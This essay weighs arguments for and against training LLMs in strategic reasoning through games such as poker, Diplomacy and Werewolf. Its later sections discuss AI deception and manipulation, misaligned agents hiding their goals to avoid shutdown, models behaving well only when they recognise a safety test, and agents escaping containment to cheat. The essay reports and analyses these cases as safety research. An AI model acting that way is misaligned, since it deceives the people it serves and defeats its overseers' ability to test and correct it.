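# Training strategic reasoning into general AI: the safety case for and against

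## What strategic reasoning is and how models are trained in it

Strategic reasoning is choosing what to do and say based on what other agents, who are also making choices, will believe and how they will respond. Poker players do it when they decide how much to bet, and so do people haggling over the price of a car. Game theory, a branch of mathematics and economics, studies it, and AI researchers have long used games to test how well machines do it. Until a few years ago, those machines were mostly programs that could only play one game. Now they are large language models (LLMs), the general systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn first from a large amount of text and then from further training on tasks.

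These models gain some strategic skill as a by-product of that training. Developers can also raise it on purpose, for instance by having a model play poker, negotiation games or Werewolf and rewarding it for winning. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this deliberate strategic training is a good idea. A model that can work out what others believe and want should be better at striking deals and noticing swindles, but also at swindling people itself. A developer who wants to go ahead needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or a training decision is acceptably safe.

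### A world that answers back

Strategic reasoning differs from ordinary planning because it has to account for how other people will interpret and respond to a choice. In poker, the right bet depends on what the opponents will make of it, which depends on how they think the bettor plays. A program that plans a rover's route across Mars has to cope with rocks, dust and considerable uncertainty, but it doesn't have to consider whether an opponent will predict the route and try to block it.

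*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses two party games to distinguish strategic reasoning from other reasoning. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other identifies it by asking yes-or-no questions. This takes deduction, but the answers don't depend on the questioner's intentions, so neither player has to outguess the other. In the paper's version of Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender wins by guessing the word before saying it by accident. The attacker has to track how suspicious the defender has become, while the defender has to work out why the attacker keeps returning to a subject.

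Strategic reasoning can also be cooperative. Wang and colleagues also built a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same set of objects, and the speaker names features of a target object one at a time. Both score higher if the listener finds the target in fewer turns. A good speaker picks the feature most informative to this listener, and a good listener draws conclusions from the speaker's choice.

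### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a game by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so that whatever one player wins the others lose. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in most negotiation. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the textbook example of a couple planning an evening. Monica would rather see a film and Gary would rather see the football, but each would rather go along with the other than go alone. Monica's payoff comes first in each cell:

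| | Gary: film | Gary: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Monica: film** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Monica: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This game has two obvious equilibria, in which both go to the film or both go to the football. In a third, they choose at random, with Monica picking the film two times in three and Gary one time in three. They then miss each other five times in nine and average 2/3 each, which is less than either would get by going along with the other's preference. If they could agree to follow a coin toss, they would average 1.5 each. So a player can know every equilibrium of a game and still not know which one the other players have in mind, which is the main difficulty in teaching machines to play with people.

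Diplomacy is the best-known mixed-motive game in AI research. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power on a map of the continent before the First World War. Thirty-four regions contain supply centres, which let their owner keep units in the field, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn, players first negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. There are no dice and every unit is equally strong, so an attack on a defended region succeeds only with support from other units, which often belong to another player. Players therefore need allies to get far, but any ally may betray them.

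In a hidden-role game, a secret minority must mislead an uninformed majority. Werewolf is the standard example. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player version with two werewolves, who know each other, and four villagers, who each know only their own role. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a player of its choice is a werewolf. Another villager, the Witch, has one potion to save the night's victim and one to poison a player. Each day every survivor speaks once, then all vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them.

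### Deception, manipulation and the will to use them

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf train something that looks a lot like lying, because a werewolf that reveals its role is soon eliminated. Philosophers usually separate lying from deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This can be done without a false statement. A householder can pack a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief, and people can also deceive by keeping quiet or by saying something true that suggests something false. Under this definition, a trick that fools nobody is only attempted deception.

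It is harder to say what "on purpose" and "belief" mean for a machine. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors answered with a formal definition that refers only to behaviour, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply it to small games. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been content with some other course of action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition when three things hold:

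1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not itself believe the proposition.

Their war game illustrates the three conditions. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. Attacking benefits T only if S is weak. S gets 2 utility for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (a weak S would rather retreat). In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. When a weak S defends, T doesn't attack, which is how it would act if it knew S was strong but not if it knew S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. A weak S would retreat if T were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent an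 attack. All three conditions therefore hold even though S makes no verbal statement.

A researcher can apply this definition by changing the situation and watching what the agent does, without settling whether a machine has real beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues checked every possible altered situation, which is easy in a game where each player makes a single move, but they expect this to become intractable in realistic settings. For most purposes, deception can be defined more loosely as causing a false belief in another agent in order to gain by it, whether through a false statement, an omission or a misleading act.

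Manipulation is influencing someone by means that bypass or exploit their judgement, whether or not anything false is said. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and works only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation and holds that manipulation always does some harm, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. That seems right for a chatbot selling investments, but it fits awkwardly with a bluff at a poker table, where everyone expects to be bluffed. Much of the argument about game training depends on whether a model treats those two situations differently.

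It is important to distinguish a model's capability (what it can do when it tries) from its propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but declines to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes risk to the combination of sufficient ability and certain tendencies. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict those changes. A model's win rate at Werewolf measures its capability, so it does not establish how the model will behave with a customer.

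### Regret matching and the poker programs

Poker was the first game of bluff in which machines beat the best humans, and the core of the method they used is simple enough to do by hand. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced it as regret matching. After each round, the player calculates how much more each action would have earned than the one it took, holding the other players' choices fixed. That difference is the action's regret. The player keeps a running total of regret for each action and, in the next round, plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

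Neller and Lanctot work through a round of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. The player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses the dollar.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings against paper | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Regret (earnings minus the −1 received) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it next | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the player now draws scissors and the opponent plays rock. The player loses another dollar, and this round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so the player next chooses rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/3.

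Regret matching is a poor way to play against a person, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict which moves the player favors and exploit that. It is more useful in self-play, where a program improves by playing against copies of itself. If both copies use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game, their strategies swing from round to round, but the average of each copy's strategies over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move a third of the time. In other games Hart and Mas-Colell's guarantee is weaker. Play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, which includes arrangements like the couple's coin toss, but the procedure doesn't ensure a good one. Counterfactual regret minimization extends the method to games with many moves and hidden cards by keeping regret totals at every decision point.

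Full-size poker has far too many decision points for that. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* how Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, got round the problem in two stages. Before the match, it solved a simplified version of the game. The resulting strategy, which they called the blueprint, was detailed for the early betting and rough for later. Once a hand reached its later stages, Libratus built a finer model of the current situation and solved it on the spot.

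Pluribus applied the approach to six-player poker in 2019. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, put this at about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American for *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear beforehand that the two-player techniques would extend that far.

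Search during play made the difference. Chess programs look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is. This is much harder in poker, because the value of a position depends on cards that some players cannot see and on what each player infers from the betting. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, said the main breakthrough was a new way to look only a few moves ahead under these conditions. It also noted that Pluribus gave up any theoretical guarantee of success. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus beat professionals without adjusting to the habits of the players it faced. Instead, it took account of how opponents in general could respond to its strategy.

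### Where self-play breaks down

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as against one who also plays an equilibrium strategy. This is why a model can train adequately against copies of itself, and why self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power.

The guarantee no longer holds when players need to coordinate. Suppose a program trains against itself on Monica and Gary's problem and both copies settle on the film. The copies coordinate perfectly with each other, but if one is paired with a person from a town where couples always go to the football, both get nothing. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem at full scale. A self-play program that was superhuman at two-player zero-sum versions of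 Diplomacy did badly in games with several humans, even with no talking allowed, because its play did not fit what human allies expected. When earlier programs had to communicate, self-play led them to invent a language that worked for the copies but that no person could read. More computing does not fix this, because games against copies contain no information about human conventions. Human data does provide that information, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained their planner by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the way people play.

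### Three routes to a strategic model

Their program, Cicero, is the leading example of one approach, which joins a separate planning engine to a language model. The engine picks the moves, and the language model writes messages to match. This design is appealing for safety because the strategy sits in a component that engineers can inspect, restrict or remove, and the language model itself doesn't need to become very good at strategy. But the engine needs a game with explicit rules and a list of legal moves, which an assistant sorting out a dispute with a landlord doesn't have.

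Another route is to train the general model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), fixed rules determine the score, with no human or AI judge. Developers use RLVR heavily for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It suits games just as well, because the rules determine who won.

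The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) describes as the predominant method for training a single agent. He et al. used it on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. They first had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, imitate winning turns by stronger models so that it learned the format and some sensible play. In the game training that followed, the model took one seat, frozen earlier copies of it filled the rest of its team, and a much stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side. Each deal fixed the seats and roles, and the model played each deal eight times. The eight plays differed because the model chose its words with some randomness.

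Say it wins two of the eight, and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO gives each play an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

Each win gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each loss gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes everything the model said and did in the two winning plays more likely, and everything in the six losing plays less likely, in proportion to those numbers. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Scoring losses as −1 would change nothing, because the division cancels the difference. The rarer result always carries more weight. With seven wins and one loss, each win would get only +0.38 and the loss −2.65. If all eight plays end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from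 that deal, so it needs an opponent it beats only some of the time.

Every turn in a play gets the same number. If the model won as a werewolf by framing an innocent villager, the framing gets +1.73, and so do the good guesses and the pleasantries. Nobody told the model to frame anyone, and no rule penalises framing.

This training sometimes makes models better at winning games. He and colleagues' model won 57% of its training games against Gemma after the imitation stage and 81% after the game training. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that across several families of hidden-role games, win-or-lose rewards taught some locally useful accusing and voting but did not reliably improve overall play. They attribute this to the sparse reward, a single bit at the end of a long conversation among many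 players. He and colleagues may have had better results because they used an imitation stage and a fixed, stronger opponent, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

Self-play is also an option here, but it is fragile. When He and colleagues let one model control both teams, it kept pace for the first 40 rounds of updates, then collapsed at around 90, producing text that ran on until it hit the length limit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did get stable self-play from language models, in two-player zero-sum games and with separate score averages for each seat. Standard methods update a model as though the other player's strategy will stay fixed. Wang and colleagues add a term to the update that estimates how a change in the model's play would alter what the other player learns next, and how much that would matter to the model in turn.

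The last route involves no training on games. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) tested three standard LLMs and three reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, on three classic games from behavioural economics. They scored each model by how many steps of "I think that you think" its choices implied. The standard models showed little strategic ability, while the reasoning models often matched or beat human players. *Strat-Reasoner* contradicts this, stating that even reasoning models do poorly among other agents because they are trained to solve problems alone. The conflict probably comes partly from the tests, since *Strat-Reasoner* is concerned with poker and diplomatic negotiation, which require much more than a few classic laboratory games. It also proposes its own training method,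 which creates some incentive to stress the gap.

The baseline results from He and colleagues support Kader and Lee, leaving aside I-think-you-think puzzles. Before any game training, the three Qwen3 models they tested won 29%, 33% and 42% of the training games against Gemma, from smallest to largest, and GPT-5-mini, a general model from OpenAI, won 64%. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so the training may have included some games. After game training, even the smallest Qwen3 won 81% against Gemma, the opponent it had practised on, well above GPT-5-mini's score. But GPT-5-mini still rated higher than all the trained models across a wider set of 17 social games.

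If a developer refuses to train a model on games, the model still has whatever strategic ability the rest of its training produced, and that ability has been growing. This is already an example of transfer, where a change in behaviour learned in one setting appears in another that was not used in training. Both the hopes and the fears about game training depend on how much more transfer there is.

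## The case for training it on purpose

People who argue for deliberately training strategic reasoning have quite different aims. Some want a cheaper way to train models, some are building agents that bargain, and some want AI systems that help people cooperate. Others argue only for measuring the ability. Google DeepMind, for example, tests finished models by having them play poker and Werewolf and recording what they do. Building the ability means changing a model so that it plays better. A good reason to measure strategic reasoning isn't automatically a reason to build more of it, though the two are easy to confuse because both use the same games.

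### A score that nobody has to judge

Social skill is hard to train because conversations rarely have a right answer. Developers often have another LLM grade the conversation. The Carnegie Mellon group that trained models on Werewolf (He and colleagues) calls such judges "expensive, noisy, and vulnerable to reward hacking". Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. If the judge gives higher grades to warm, confident messages, the model learns to write those, whether or not they achieve anything. In a game, a short program determines who won, regardless of how charming the messages are.

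Liu and colleagues also object that training on mathematics requires experts to first write problems with known answers. In self-play, the games supply the feedback instead, and the opponent improves along with the model, so the games stay challenging. Winning matters little to them. They use competition as a "training scaffold" for habits of reasoning that they hope will be useful elsewhere.

These advantages matter only if winning requires the skills the developer wants. Fixed rules stop a model from flattering its grader, but they don't stop it from winning in ways the developer would dislike, such as framing innocent villagers. He and colleagues accept that "hidden-role games reward deception", and that a model could simply learn the habits of the one opponent it trains against. If the skills didn't transfer beyond the games, a cheap and reliable score would only have produced a good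 Werewolf player.

Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero before moving to OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt that developers need games for this purpose. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports. There is no rule for determining which report is best, yet the tool does well, which he takes as proof that models can succeed without "easily verifiable rewards". This case for games weakens as training without fixed rules improves.

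Brown also gives an example of how self-play can go wrong in mathematics. One model sets problems and another tries to solve them. The setter can win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, which are hard for a language model and teach it very little.

### Agents that bargain for people

People are starting to use AI agents to deal with vendors, manage company email and recommend investments. The person an agent acts for is its principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that the usual training goals of honesty and helpfulness don't protect a principal, because a reply can be "honest and useful to a counterparty, yet strategically costly to the principal".

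Suppose an agent is selling a car for someone who would take £8,000, and the buyer would pay up to £10,000. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for bargaining agents, uses a simple model of how a ruthless buyer responds. If the agent reveals the £8,000 limit, the buyer offers exactly that and won't go higher, so a frank answer can cost the seller up to £2,000. If the agent reveals only a weakness, such as a deadline, the buyer concedes at most half of the £2,000 between the two limits, so the seller gets no more than £9,000.

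*Loyal Agents* proposes training agents not to leak information that the other side can exploit, and not to let the other side's planted claims sway their decisions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) goes further and trains models directly to bargain, divide up goods and coordinate around different preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) argues that general intelligence isn't enough to produce these skills, because agents work out what the other side wants and then tend to concede it without getting anything in return. The paper concludes that they lack the ability to turn social inference into a strategy over several turns.

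The builders of game-playing programs learned to expect exploitation. "Humans are really good at sniffing out weaknesses and finding exploits," Noam Brown said on Imbue's podcast (*Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023), so his poker programs aimed for an equilibrium. Meta AI (2022), announcing its Diplomacy agent Cicero, described how an agent that has only imitated human play goes wrong. If another player says he is glad they agreed that the agent would leave Paris, it may well move out, even when there was no such agreement and leaving is a blunder. This happens because, in the human games it learned from, players wrote messages like that only after a real agreement.

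How much protection a principal needs depends on the counterparty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expects a stronger agent to be "better placed to spot the flaw" in a weaker one and build a strategy around it. But *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* describes its ruthless buyer as harsher than today's LLM counterparties, which "frequently fail to exploit a known reservation value" (the principal's limit). This is some evidence that the problem isn't urgent, but it's not very reassuring over the longer run, because LLM counterparties are improving and some counterparties will be people.

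A more serious difficulty is that protecting people may not require much strategic training. A developer could forbid the agent to state its principal's limit, or make it ask before accepting a deal. If simple rules like these protected people about as well as training did, most of this case would disappear. To defend its principal, a loyal agent also has to keep secrets and recognise false deadlines, but it doesn't need to invent false deadlines. Rewarding an agent for profit alone encourages it to do both.

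Meta's remedy was Cicero's separate planning engine. Brown says many AI safety researchers liked this design because it made the system easy to steer. But he expects most of the scaffolding that engineers build around language models to become unnecessary as the models improve. A separate planner might become unnecessary too.

### Promises and threats

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, want AI systems that help people and machines find arrangements that benefit everyone involved. They name four things this takes: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making believable commitments, and institutions such as courts and reputation systems. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs they use, shows why good intentions aren't enough. Row's payoff comes first:

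| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row: defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row and Column each earn 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get nothing. Now suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, Column does. Column then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates and both get 1. To make this work, Row has to understand Column's incentives, explain the offer and make it credible. An agent that was merely nice would cooperate unconditionally and lose 0.5 if Column defected.

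But the same skill also works for threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they get 0 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver can commit to going straight, the other must choose between swerving for 0.5 and crashing for 0, so the committed driver gets the larger share.

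Understanding people helps an agent find their weak points as well as their interests, and learning to be believed also helps it lie. Dafoe and colleagues therefore concede that "it may be hard to differentially train cooperative skill" without also training coercion. They argue, however, that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train stay about level, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also note that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, parasitic ones in biological evolution and human history.

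The cancelling depends on the gains being broadly distributed, which Dafoe and colleagues assume in their hypothesis. This condition looks hard to meet when a strategically trained model talks to an ordinary customer who hasn't had the training. It would be easier to meet if both parties had agents of similar ability. Dafoe and colleagues also say the argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth, and less well for coercion that destroys things, where they have to rely on deterrence.

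Their case doesn't extend to two-player zero-sum games, which they write give agents "no opportunity" to learn to cooperate. They also think such games represent real life poorly. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Their case therefore supports training on bargaining or Diplomacy, but hardly on two-player poker. Werewolf falls in between, since teammates must cooperate but one team's win is the other's loss.

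Better strategists might also cooperate less. If two players know exactly how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. A player who sees this has no reason to cooperate in the previous round either, and so on back to the start. Players who don't look that far ahead can do better. Dafoe and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and cite evidence that people sometimes contribute more to a common pot when they have to decide quickly. If strategically trained models reached fewer mutually beneficial deals than untrained ones, the cooperative argument would count against the training.

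### Games as a place to watch

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, a public contest in which general models play one another, at first only at chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explained that ordinary benchmarks become less useful over time because models may have seen the answers during training, and because the scores no longer distinguish the models once they all score near 100%. Human judges avoid those problems, but their judgments are subjective. Games give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success" and get harder as the opponents improve.

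In February 2026 Game Arena added Werewolf and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess, unlike the real world, is a game of perfect information. Poker tests how models handle risk when they can't see every card. Werewolf tests what Kelly calls the "soft skills" of future assistants, such as communicating, negotiating and coping with ambiguity. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) also emphasised jobs in which several agents must work together. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said on DEV Community that the field needs "much harder and robust benchmarks".

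Kelly also gives a safety reason. Models take turns as werewolf and villager, so researchers can probe their ability to deceive "without the stakes of real-world deployment". Meta AI had similarly hoped that Diplomacy would serve as a "safe sandbox". This argument seems right, though limited, since it's better to discover that a model is good at deception in a party game than after it is deployed.

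But this argument supports measuring strategic reasoning, not training it into a model. When a finished model plays Werewolf, its lies end with the game and the model is unchanged. Training changes the model, so it carries whatever it learned into later tasks, even if the training took place in a sandbox.

Even when used just as a measurement, Werewolf is informative about models' propensities only if their behavior in the game predicts their behavior outside it. If researchers found no such relation, the safety reason for watching models play would be much weaker.

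Measuring strategic reasoning can also encourage developers to train it. A public leaderboard gives them a reason to train for higher scores, and they could use the code Google has published for its game environments. Google hopes that language models will eventually reach "a level of play beyond what is currently possible".

### Recognising manipulation

Kelly makes a larger claim for Werewolf, calling the research "fundamental to building AI agents that act as reliable safeguards against bad actors". A villager has to notice when a player's story doesn't fit that player's votes, and an agent handling someone's money has a similar task. The tactics in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* include offers that are supposedly about to expire but keep improving, and legal limits that the other side has made up. An agent that doesn't understand why someone would invent a deadline is likely to believe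 it.

A model probably needs to understand manipulation to recognise it, but it is less clear whether it needs to practise manipulating. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) describes training that includes such practice. An attacker model looks for prompts that draw harmful answers from a defender model, and both improve through self-play. An attacker trained alone tends to repeat itself, but a defender that learns forces it to keep finding new attacks. In theory, a defender that reaches equilibrium can handle any attack the game allows, though training may stop well short of that point.

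If the attacker and defender are separate models, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker in the laboratory. The developer can't do this when one model learns every role through game training, which weakens the case for that kind of training. The case would be weaker still if models that had only studied labelled examples of manipulation detected it equally well, or if playing both sides improved lying faster than it improved detection.

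### If the skill is coming anyway

Brown's views on generality are relevant to whether refusing to train strategic reasoning would achieve much. In 2023 he told Imbue that the search methods behind the best poker and Go programs were "relatively domain specific", and that a "truly general way" of using more computation before acting would unlock a lot of potential. Reasoning models now do something like this. By 2025 he thought working on general reasoning was more valuable than working on methods for particular games, and he expected a general model to one day play the card game Magic: The Gathering at a superhuman level "out of the box".

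He also no longer thinks that programs need a dedicated component for modelling other agents. He now holds that "if these models become smart enough, they develop things like theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others believe and want). His team at OpenAI was studying how models cooperate and compete, in the hope that billions of AIs might together build something like a civilisation. On this view, strategic ability will keep growing even if a particular developer decides not to train its models on poker.

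The argument that developers should therefore build the skill in the open comes from other sources. Meta AI released Cicero's code so that other researchers could build on it "in a responsible manner". Dafoe and colleagues argue for starting early because cooperation relies on conventions and institutions, and bad ones are hard to replace once many systems depend on them. Openness helps only if defenders make more use of the published methods than swindlers do, and a wave of fraud built on released code would be strong evidence against openness.

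The two halves of this argument are in some tension. If ordinary training will soon produce the same ability, deliberate training adds little, and a developer loses little by declining to do it. If deliberate training adds a lot, ordinary training won't produce that extra ability, or at least not soon, and building it early leaves less time to prepare defences. A supporter can reply that deliberate training lets developers choose which kind of strategist they get, for instance by using games that reward keeping promises. That reply is reasonable, but it only justifies training on games chosen for that purpose.

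## The case against training it on purpose

Most of the arguments against deliberately training AI in strategic reasoning come from people writing about something broader. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the race to build AI that pursues goals. Peter Park and his co-authors surveyed deception by AI systems in general. Three researchers at the University of Idaho wrote about the ethics of training deceptive AI and want such research to continue under safeguards. Their arguments are still relevant to training AI on games, though each rests on a premise that a supporter of such training can dispute.

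### Skill that outruns alignment

Developers can't yet set a model's goals reliably, so a model may end up misaligned, pursuing goals they didn't intend. How much harm it then does depends on its abilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count deception and persuasion among the abilities that matter most. An agent whose operators would shut it down if they knew its goals has good reason to hide them until it is beyond their control. Until robots improve, it would also need to persuade people to act for it, and in a government or company with a steep hierarchy, persuading the leaders would be enough. Bengio and colleagues don't expect deals with such an agent to help much, because it would keep them only until it was strong enough to do without them.

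If a model has a 2% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 10% chance of achieving its goals, the overall risk is 0.2%. If strategic training raises that 10% to 20%, developers have to cut the chance of misalignment to 1% to keep the overall risk the same. The argument holds only if strategic training does make a misaligned model more likely to succeed, and alignment isn't improving fast enough to compensate.

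Supporters reply that strategic skill also serves honest ends. A mediator needs it, and so does an agent keeping its principal's lowest acceptable price secret. This benefit should be weighed against the risk, but it does not make a misaligned model safer.

A better reply is that ordinary training already yields the skill. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call deception "an intrinsic companion of advanced intelligence" in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Deception*, a survey published in the journal Patterns in 2024, that making a model more truthful could make it a better deceiver, because a more accurate picture of the world includes a more accurate picture of its opponents' beliefs. But game training clearly improves a model's play, as He and colleagues' win rates showed. Developers could test the model on people before and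 after game training to find out whether any of that gain helps it steer people outside the game.

Bengio's argument applies to much more than games, since he and his co-authors also list programming, hacking and long-term planning among the dangerous abilities. He wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks. In it he blames trial-and-error training in general, because it produces systems that search for whatever actions best achieve their goals, and "a larger model, trained longer, searches better". Someone who accepts coding agents but objects to training on poker therefore has to show that poker makes a model more dangerous than the same amount of training on coding.

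### Lessons that leave the game

In 2017 researchers at Meta trained a program to bargain over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items of little value to it so that it could later give them up as if making a concession. The researchers wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Park and colleagues collect many such cases and dispute Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest. They find it unsurprising that systems become deceptive when "trained in environments that select for deception", and they think Meta could have used a collaborative game instead to study cooperation with people.

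A program that only bargains over toy items can't use its tricks elsewhere, but a general model goes on to talk to customers. It may have learned a broad habit, roughly "mislead people when it helps", rather than the narrower "bluff when playing Werewolf". Both habits produce the same moves and the same score in the game, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple case of the same problem. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

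The natural reply is that people who bluff at poker mostly don't cheat their customers, and a model may have no more trouble telling the two apart. A developer can check this by training two copies of a model, one with the games and one without, and comparing how often each misleads people in ordinary work. There is some reason for concern, because *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code without warning the user made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. That experiment differs from training on games, though, because the user receiving the code hasn't agreed to a game.

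Even if the worry is justified, it counts against some games much more than others. In Werewolf, a werewolf has to mislead the villagers, whereas a speaker who misleads the listener in Wang and colleagues' cooperative game lowers both players' scores.

### Tests that a strategist can see through

A safety test is a strategic situation, because evaluators watch how a model behaves and then decide whether to release it, retrain it or shut it down. A model that is good at predicting how others will respond could work out that behaving well during the test leads to release. Park and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to pollute less only while regulators were testing them.

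Safety tests are less informative when unsafe models can recognise them. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and passes all the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time, and behave safely whenever they do, the test catches only 45% of them and the chance rises to 5.8%. If they always recognise it, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test. Developers rely on tests for nearly everything else they claim about a model's safety, including any claim that a model trained to bluff in a game doesn't bluff outside it.

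The risk that a model will cheat on tests counts against game training only if the games make the model better at recognising tests or more inclined to exploit them, and if the model has some goal that passing would serve. The clearest example that Park and colleagues give involved no strategic reasoning. In a simulation of evolution, researchers eliminated digital organisms that reproduced too quickly in a test environment. The survivors reproduced slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. Selection produced this behaviour, so the organisms didn't have to understand the test. Bengio and colleagues likewise fear that efforts to detect deception will select for models that hide it better. A developer can therefore have this problem even without training models on games.

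Supporters can add that models already detect when someone is evaluating them, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Starace and colleagues argue that researchers have to build deceptive systems under controlled conditions to learn how to detect them. A strategically trained model could then help evaluators find which of their tests are easy to game. This seems a good reason to train such a model for study, but not to release it.

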